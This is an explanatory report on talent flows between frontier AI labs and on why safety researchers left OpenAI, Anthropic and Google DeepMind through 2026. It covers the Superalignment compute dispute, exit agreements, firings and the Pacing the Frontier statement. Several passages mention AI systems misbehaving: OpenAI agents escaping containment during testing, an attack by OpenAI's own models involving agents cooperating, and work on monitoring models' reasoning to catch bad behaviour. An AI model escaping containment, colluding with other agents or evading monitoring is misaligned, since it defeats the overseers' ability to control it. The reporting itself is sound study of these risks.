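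The ratio of arrivals to departures can mislead even if the counts are perfect, because it depends heavily on growth. Suppose 10% of staff quit each year at two labs, close to the 9% that SignalFire found among engineers at large technology companies in 2026. One lab has 1,000 people and grows by 27%, as DeepMind did. It has to hire 370 people, 270 to grow and 100 to replace those who left, so its ratio is 3.7 to 1. The other has 500 people and grows by 152%, as Anthropic did. It hires 810 and loses 50, so its ratio is about 16 to 1, more than four times as high even though the same share of staff quit.

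By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's growth and its 22 arrivals per departure imply that about 7% of its researchers and engineers quit each year, against about 21% at OpenAI. These estimates could be well off because they combine growth since 2022 with ratios from 2025. But SignalFire's retention figures also imply lower yearly losses at Anthropic, about 11% against 18% at OpenAI. Anthropic seems to keep its people better than OpenAI, though its faster growth explains part of the difference between their ratios of arrivals to departures.

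The fall in DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures, from 12 to 2, is more ambiguous. If 10% of its staff left every year, a slowdown in growth from 110% a year to 10% would be enough to cause that drop. The starting ratio may also be too high, because it covers the quarter in spring 2023 when Google merged Brain into DeepMind, and Zeki may have counted Brain's researchers as arrivals.

Google's own figures fit this reading. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs there accepted (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). SignalFire put Anthropic's acceptance rate at 95%. Google's ratio can fall even with fewer departures if it is also hiring fewer people. However, Google's comparison ends before the August departures and counts a project leader the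 same as a new graduate.

Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them and related systems, compared with 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind could still have gained specialists overall. If two people joined for each one who left, it gained about 31 specialists and lost about 19 for every 100 departures. These specialists became a smaller share of the staff, and the newcomers may have been less experienced.

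The evidence that DeepMind has lost ground to its rivals is stronger in Europe. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, the steepest drop Zeki found for any major AI lab in any region. Part of the reason is that other labs, including Anthropic and the French company Mistral, began hiring there.

### The departures from Google in 2026

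In mid-June 2026, Google lost Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic within about two days. Jumper had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. By August, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind.

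Neither Shazeer nor Jumper explained his decision. Shazeer called it difficult and praised his colleagues at Google, as Moyo (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, doubts that he left mainly for money and thinks he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which was planning more work in biology. This is an informed guess. If Kahn is right, the departure is worse for Google than being outbid, since Google could have raised its offer.

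On 5 August, Dean left Google with Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had jointly led Gemini's technical work, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026). Shazeer had already gone, so Google had lost three of the project's leaders in seven weeks. Vinyals had joined Google 13 years earlier after an email exchange with Dean, and it was Dean who persuaded him to leave. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google said the departures were unrelated to Hassabis's decision to step back on the same day.

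Unlike Shazeer and Jumper, the four founders did not join a direct rival. Google invested in their company and will supply it with computing power for at least the first year (GeekWire), so Google may still profit from their work. The Week's *Google* (2026) reports that Cade Metz, in the New York Times, attributed Dean's move to plentiful venture capital and the chance to run his own company.

Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons for the wider run of departures: rivals' pay, the hope of getting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and frustration at being behind. One engineer, who had long worked 60-hour weeks, said people were burning out. Google offered some employees large retention bonuses, but staff said these did not solve the problem. Others complained to Kahn about bureaucracy and risk aversion. Sources told Axios that the Pentagon agreement often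 came up in exit interviews, though Google denies that many people left because of it.

Nearly all of these people spoke anonymously and they were a small part of the lab's staff, so their accounts can't show which reason mattered most. Several of the reasons reinforce one another. A lab that falls behind asks its staff to work longer hours and moves chips from their projects to its main model, and both give them more reason to accept an outside offer. Axios also noted in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) that one prominent departure can prompt others, because the best-known researchers attract colleagues.

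Google soon caught up despite the losses. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, first on its index of model performance. Google had said by August that it was training Gemini 4, so the people who left may have shaped much of it.

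## Why do safety researchers leave, and what happens to the work they leave?

Safety researchers look for ways to keep AI models under human control and to find dangerous behaviour before release. They need the same scarce chips as the colleagues who make models more capable, and rival labs recruit both groups. Many safety researchers have publicly explained why they left, whereas Shazeer and Jumper gave no reasons for leaving Google. A few safety researchers gave up a lot of money to leave.

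### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, which is the work of trying to make AI systems do what people intend. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute to do much of the remaining work. They hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had obtained by then to the problem over those four years.

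*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity in between. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Tech Brew relays a 2026 New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

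The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have disputed breaking it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity then tripled, 5% of the old total would be less than 2% of the new one. OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute to the research, so it might have counted their compute too. The source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

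Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips, never came back to work after that. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

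Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach, with more testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less theoretical work on future ones. The dispute was therefore partly about which research would make AI safer. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that the researchers might do better inside OpenAI's main research division than on their own, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) places the case in a pattern seen earlier at Meta and Google, in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team and cut its resources. When its members complain in public, the company breaks up the team and declares its work everyone's responsibility.

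Sutskever then founded SSI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and said that his new team would continue the same mission. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the company's alignment research but left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work, which suggests that not everyone left for Leike's reasons. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab.

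### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and criticised it risked losing a lot of money. At most companies, employees keep their vested shares when they leave. A standard OpenAI termination letter said that people with vested units, the company's version of shares, had to sign a legal release within 60 days to keep them. The exit papers also contained a promise not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms, as saying that the promise lasted for life and that even mentioning it broke the agreement.

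An employee who had already earned the shares therefore had to choose between keeping them and being free to speak. The secrecy clause also made it hard for colleagues who were thinking of leaving to learn about this choice in advance. According to Business Insider, an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, for the company that held OpenAI's employee shares. The papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel shares. Altman's signature shows he had the chance to find out, but it does not prove that he knew, because executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI removed the terms, told former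 staff it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the promise not to criticise it.

The agreements limit what outsiders can infer from the earlier departures. Someone who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet to protect their shares. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their shares. The rise in public criticism after that month may reflect greater freedom to speak as well as worse conditions inside the company.

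### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI quit publicly within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in a farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of a particular failure. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT, because she feared the company would come under pressure to exploit what people confide to a chatbot. OpenAI had said advertising would not influence the chatbot's answers.

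OpenAI had also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

The resignation that drew the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, 27, who worked on pre-training rather than safety. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

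Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said that researchers carry on despite seeing the dangers because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

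Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. The percentage is a personal judgement, but his description of the research is better evidence, because he runs it and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, so belief in the danger cannot by itself explain why people leave.

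Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay in early October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", a method he thought was no longer safe for more capable models. He pointed to the company's failure to contain its agents during testing. Robinson praised his colleagues' intentions but said constant launches left too little time for care. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup so one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working with more outside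 testers and improving live monitoring.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that the company had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

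OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not publish details of what any of the three researchers had done.

Forlini (2026) reports the accounts of all three in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for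 putting safety above its short-term interests. He worked with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored, and the three said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They also warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the case to limit outside auditors or end its work with METR.

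Both sides agree that the dispute concerned access to information, at least for Korbak and Wang. They disagree about whether the researchers had permission, and outsiders can't settle that without the company's evidence. OpenAI has good reasons to guard its technical secrets, and an employer may keep quiet about a dismissal to protect the people involved or to prepare for a lawsuit. But someone whose job is to inform an auditor must constantly decide how much to share. If the rules are unclear and the penalty is dismissal, the next person in that job is safest sharing less. The dismissals could therefore weaken outside oversight of OpenAI even if all three were justified.

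The researchers' worst fear about METR has not come true. It was among the outside groups that OpenAI brought in for its November assessments.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about weak security at the company. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned (discussed in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). Outsiders can't check his version of that conversation either.

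### Disagreement, distrust, resources and money

Most of these people had more than one reason to leave. Coxon and Robinson disagreed with their employers about how much risk was acceptable. Leike disagreed with OpenAI about priorities and also lacked the compute to do his job. More compute might have kept him there longer, but it would not have resolved Coxon's objection and might have strengthened it. Turner left Google DeepMind over the military's use of its models, a separate concern from losing control of them.

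Researchers also commonly leave because they distrust their lab's leaders, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. Lawfare argues that the departures of Sutskever and Leike made it harder to see the 2023 board crisis as ordinary corporate politics, because OpenAI should have appealed to top researchers who took the dangers seriously.

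Others left because they wanted to speak more freely. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for the arrival of AGI, quit OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. Fortune (2024) reports that he objected to growing limits on what he could publish. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously from outside the industry, since they often dismiss such claims from insiders as hype. Kokotajlo had complained to Fortune of a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks, and of the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff over what researchers could publish.

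Money is the hardest motive to judge, because few people announce that they left for a better offer. Some of these researchers clearly lost financially by leaving. Coxon told Axios that he quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he believed that this would cost him his shares. These sacrifices make it hard to explain their warnings as an attempt to profit, though they don't show that the warnings were right.

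Safety concerns and financial motives are harder to separate for people who moved to Anthropic. The company's valuation rose almost a hundredfold between the spring of 2024 and its first day of trading, so a researcher who joined that spring because of worries about OpenAI may also have become very rich. Nobody could have counted on that gain at the time, and it doesn't show why anyone moved.

Public statements also give a distorted picture of why safety researchers leave. Someone who leaves for higher pay or a shorter commute has little reason to write an open letter, so disagreements over risk are probably overrepresented. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements had the opposite effect because they discouraged critics from speaking.

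### What the old lab loses and where the work goes

Researchers who change labs can take their ideas and experience with them, and anyone can use published methods. Leike said his plans at Anthropic included using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, which his old team at OpenAI had studied in its December 2023 experiments. If Anthropic gave him the chips that OpenAI had refused him, the field may have gained from his move.

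Some safety work can only be done at the lab that has the model. A researcher at Anthropic cannot test an unreleased OpenAI model, read its training records or object in the meeting where OpenAI decides whether to release it. OpenAI can hire a replacement for a researcher who leaves, but the newcomer may lack the standing that made managers listen. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), led by Korbak and Balesni, made one of the best-known arguments for reading models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI dismissed both researchers a little over two months after it disclosed an attack in which nobody had switched on that kind of monitoring.

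The influence of the safety researchers who leave may matter more than their number. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that when OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his role overseeing catastrophic risks in 2024, a former senior employee thought the company had lost the last person in a safety role with real power. This is one anonymous person's opinion, and later events count against the idea that nobody was left to object. Constantin reports that in the same week the October dismissals became public, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

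People who leave the labs lose access to unreleased models but may gain independence. An outside group such as METR can examine models from several companies, and its staff do not rely on any one of them for equity. But outsiders see only what a lab agrees to show them, so they cannot fully replace the staff who left. People also move in the other direction. Balesni worked at Apollo Research, another outside testing group, before he joined OpenAI, and Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board from outside.

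Safety researchers may do better work when many of them work at the same lab, because they can check one another's results and argue together for compute. But if they gather at the most careful companies, other companies, such as xAI, will have fewer people who can recognise a dangerous model. If the main danger comes from the least careful lab, moving ten good researchers from that lab to Anthropic could raise the overall risk, even if they publish more afterwards. Hubinger's statement shows that Anthropic's success in recruiting safety researchers has not yet produced a plan for controlling superintelligence.

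There is too little data on safety teams to show which effect is larger. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI's long-term risks had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months, but he had left by then and his estimate depends on whom he counted. SignalFire's figures on moves between labs cover engineers in general. No lab seems to regularly publish the number of its safety staff or the share of compute they receive, and after 2024 a single pledged percentage would be of little use unless the lab defined it.

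*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. The count ends two months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, too early to show any effect on the company's output. It also leaves out research the labs keep secret, so a fall in papers could mean that they are doing less research or just publishing less of it.

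The count is more useful for judging which work would survive if its authors left. Of the 80 papers, 31 dealt with better ways to train models on human feedback. Some of this research also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company has a commercial reason to continue it whoever leaves. Only one paper studied models deliberately built to misbehave, and none dealt with the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies' incentive to work on either subject to grow much. With so few people in these areas, one or two departures could end a lab's work on them. Two years later, the Hugging Face attack involved cooperation between AI agents. The labs may have studied the problem more since the count ended, but their published research had not prepared them for it.

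## Do scarce researchers make their employers more cautious?

Researchers who leave a lab can weaken its safety work, but the risk of losing them may make its managers more careful. A lab that can't easily replace its researchers has to keep their trust, which it may lose by taking risks they find unacceptable. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) cites an OpenAI investor who thinks chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their top researchers. Investors who believe this may accept some delay to keep staff.

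### What the threat to leave depends on

Researchers who are hard to replace can bargain for many things, including pay, chips and the freedom to choose their projects. They make a lab more cautious only if enough of them use that bargaining power to push for safety.

The effect also depends on which researchers care about safety. A lab may release its next model later if someone who leads training runs resigns, but it may release sooner if it loses someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and kept releasing new models.

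Researchers usually also have to act together, because a large lab can survive most single resignations, and they need another employer to go to. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Altman back largely by threatening to leave together, and Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft had guaranteed a job to anyone who did. A threat over safety can work the same way only if some rival is both more careful and able to pay. If every lab takes similar risks, a worried researcher can only leave the industry, as Coxon did. Employers may mind that less, since no competitor gains.

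Even a united staff may fail to make a lab more cautious if caution costs too much. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost a lab $300 million in sales, about 5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in its latest reported quarter, and that each of the lab's best researchers is worth $100 million to it. The lab should then accept the delay to keep four of them, but not to keep two. If the delay would cost $3 billion, more than 30 would have to be ready to leave. These numbers are invented, but Curi reports that last year's pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, so losing a handful of them could plausibly cost a lab more than a short delay, but hardly more than a long one that sent customers to a rival.

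### Does a reputation for safety help a lab hire?

Anthropic has the highest safety grades of the main labs and seems to keep its staff longest. But its shares also rose very quickly, so hiring and retention figures can't show how many people came for its reputation for safety.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a damaged reputation does not stop a lab from hiring. Several of its safety researchers criticised it publicly in 2024, yet far more researchers and engineers joined it in 2025 than left. OpenAI may still have lost some of the people who cared most about safety because of the criticism, or had to pay others more, but counting arrivals would not reveal either effect.

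A lab's reputation among applicants also depends mainly on what they can see, such as its safety framework and its position on a new law. They can't see an unreleased model's test results or learn that managers let a risky experiment continue. A lab can therefore gain much of the hiring benefit by taking public positions, which usually costs less than delaying a model.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

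On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI systems may soon automate much of AI research, and that their abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical methods and the rules that would let people "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems do much of it.

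*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the statement's signatories want the means to slow down later if that becomes necessary. They want this because, they say, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They do not call for a slowdown now, although some headlines said they did.

Many of the signatories would be hard for a lab to replace. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta's AI lab (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines Lab (John Schulman). Anthropic's chief science officer (Jared Kaplan), OpenAI's chief research officer (Mark Chen) and the head of AI safety at Google (Anca Dragan) also signed. OpenAI's staff supplied 394 of the names, about a third, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

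Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles. Altman said in an interview on the day of publication that the pace of AI development might have to be limited so society could adapt.

The statement is good evidence that some of the labs' most senior researchers are concerned about the speed of AI development, but not that they forced their employers to do anything. It contains no demands on the companies and no threats to resign, and one signatory, Dario Amodei, runs a lab himself. Endorsing it also carried little risk, because limits that apply to everyone would not put either company behind its rivals.

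The statement's main effect on researchers' bargaining power may be indirect. Schulman wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to object to a plan now knows that hundreds of colleagues share the underlying worry, which makes it easier for them to act together.

Zuckerberg did not adopt his chief scientist's view. In September, Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Musk supported him. Zuckerberg answered that every lab already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote.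 He also argued that labs should spend most of their compute on serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

Meta's delay, if it happened as he described, shows that a lab can sometimes wait without an agreement, but not what Meta would do if waiting meant falling far behind in the underlying models. Zhao and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, had both signed the July statement. It is not publicly known whether they tried to change Zuckerberg's mind.

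### Brockman's cancelled donation

The best-documented case of staff pressure in 2026 concerns political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

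*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages from the dispute. On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a blog post before the company published it. In the post, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had supported the group in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represented the company.

Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote this privately to colleagues and never announced the decision, so he had no public reason to flatter his critics. His words make it likely that staff pressure mattered. But Leading the Future had expected the money by the end of March, so he may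 have had doubts well before the June messages. He also left himself free to donate later.

The political effect was modest. Leading the Future kept Brockman's first donation of $25 million and had also received $50 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave a total of just over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Brockman's first donation alone was more than 100 times that amount. Employees had more effect by making his spending awkward at work than they could have had by trying to match it.

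### OpenAI's change of position on regulation

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source disliked the change, so the researchers were not exaggerating their own importance.

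An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation. The spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gives the same reason for supporting binding national safety rules and, until Congress passes them, state laws.

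The timing partly supports OpenAI's account. In August, the month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But an attack by OpenAI's own models would also have helped employees who wanted stricter rules win the argument, so both explanations can be true. Curi's sources offer a third explanation, that executives now think some regulation is inevitable and want to shape it. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason contributed.

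Employees' preferences were not the only influence on OpenAI's decisions, even in politics. When Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for more AI regulation, Lehane told OpenAI's staff that the company would not make similar donations because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). OpenAI also signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September, and a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

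### Why the threat often fails

Google's Pentagon agreement is hard to reconcile with the theory. The employees who asked Pichai to refuse it had an obvious alternative employer in Anthropic, yet Google signed. Perhaps its managers thought few of them would leave, or that the business was worth losing some of them. Curi writes that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon, but Anthropic's staff and chief executive largely agreed about the limits.

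Employees' shares give them a reason to accept risks. An employee with $20 million in a lab's shares loses $1 million if a delay cuts the share price by 5%. Coxon gave up shares to leave, but most of his colleagues who shared his worries stayed. Some may have stayed because they thought they could do more good inside the lab, which is a respectable reason but makes a threat to resign less believable.

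Scarce researchers can also push a lab to move faster. Shazeer first left Google because it was too slow to sell his chatbot, and some of the staff who left in 2026 were frustrated that their lab was behind. A lab that postpones its best model may keep the researchers who want more testing and lose those who want to work on the leading model. If the second group is larger or harder to replace, competition for researchers makes the lab less cautious.

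An employer can also refuse what a valued researcher wants and accept the loss. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after managers repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources, according to a Financial Times report relayed by American Bazaar. He wanted to study how models could keep learning without forgetting what they already know. The dispute was over compute, not safety, but it shows that a senior researcher with seven years at the company could still be refused. The scarcest researchers are often managers themselves, with their own projects to protect. Tworek's requests led to a stand-off with Pachocki, who later signed the July statement.

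Employers can limit researchers' influence more directly by firing them. OpenAI denies that it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for raising concerns, but their standing in the field did not protect their jobs, and their former colleagues may now be less willing to object.

### Influence on a particular model

Altman's return, Brockman's donation and the state bills all show staff influencing their employer, but none of them changed when or how a lab trained or released a particular model. Employees can affect public positions more easily because everyone at the company can read a blog post or a bill and see whether management has given way. Far fewer people know the details of a training run, those who do usually have to keep them secret, and stopping a run costs the company more than changing a public position.

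OpenAI has slowed or stopped work on models, but it gave other reasons for doing so. It slowed its training in August after the Hugging Face attack, and in October it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. Employees design and run such tests, so they affect releases by supplying evidence. But a lab could respond to that evidence even if it could easily replace the employees who produced it.

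Balesni's last project at OpenAI came closer to bargaining over how labs train models. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so that people could still monitor it. Such commitments could have ruled out some designs for future models. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed the work with directors and senior executives and understood that they supported it. OpenAI dismissed him before the work was finished, and the three could only urge the company to continue it.

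Researchers probably have some influence that the public never sees. Managers may drop a risky plan because they expect their best researchers to object, so nobody has to resign or sign a letter. Public cases therefore cannot show that researchers never delay a model.

Automation may weaken whatever influence researchers have over their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* expects the danger to be greatest if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI. A lab at that stage would need fewer human researchers and would lose less if they resigned.

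## Has rivalry brought model releases forward?

There is no public case of researchers making a lab delay a particular model, but rivals have changed release dates. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best. A week later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Few chief executives have admitted this so directly, but he did not say which releases he meant, and OpenAI had already promised its next model, o3-mini, for the end of that month.

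Most of the other evidence comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. The companies usually reply that they tested the model properly or had planned the launch anyway.

### ChatGPT and Bard

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's managers gave staff about two weeks to release a chatbot. The company was still preparing GPT-4, so the team used an older model, GPT-3.5. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some executives feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. The Atlantic later reported that rumours had spread at OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that a few employees were uneasy about the rush. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

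OpenAI's managers also told staff that they wanted to learn from users before releasing GPT-4. That was another reason to launch early, so it is impossible to say how much the rumours mattered.

The rumours were partly right, since Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It opened access in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI may therefore have hurried to release ChatGPT before a competitor that was deliberately waiting, and ChatGPT's release then weakened Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude private.

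Google had also built chatbots and kept them from the public. Nolan recounts that it changed course after ChatGPT appeared because it feared for its search business. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its reviews of possible harms.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the manager responsible for AI governance had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. Google called Bard an experiment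 and said it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

The evidence of rivalry is clearer for Bard than for ChatGPT. Google had held its chatbots back for more than a year, then changed its view of acceptable risk within two months of a competitor's launch. It was competing for search users and the advertisers who pay to reach them.

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

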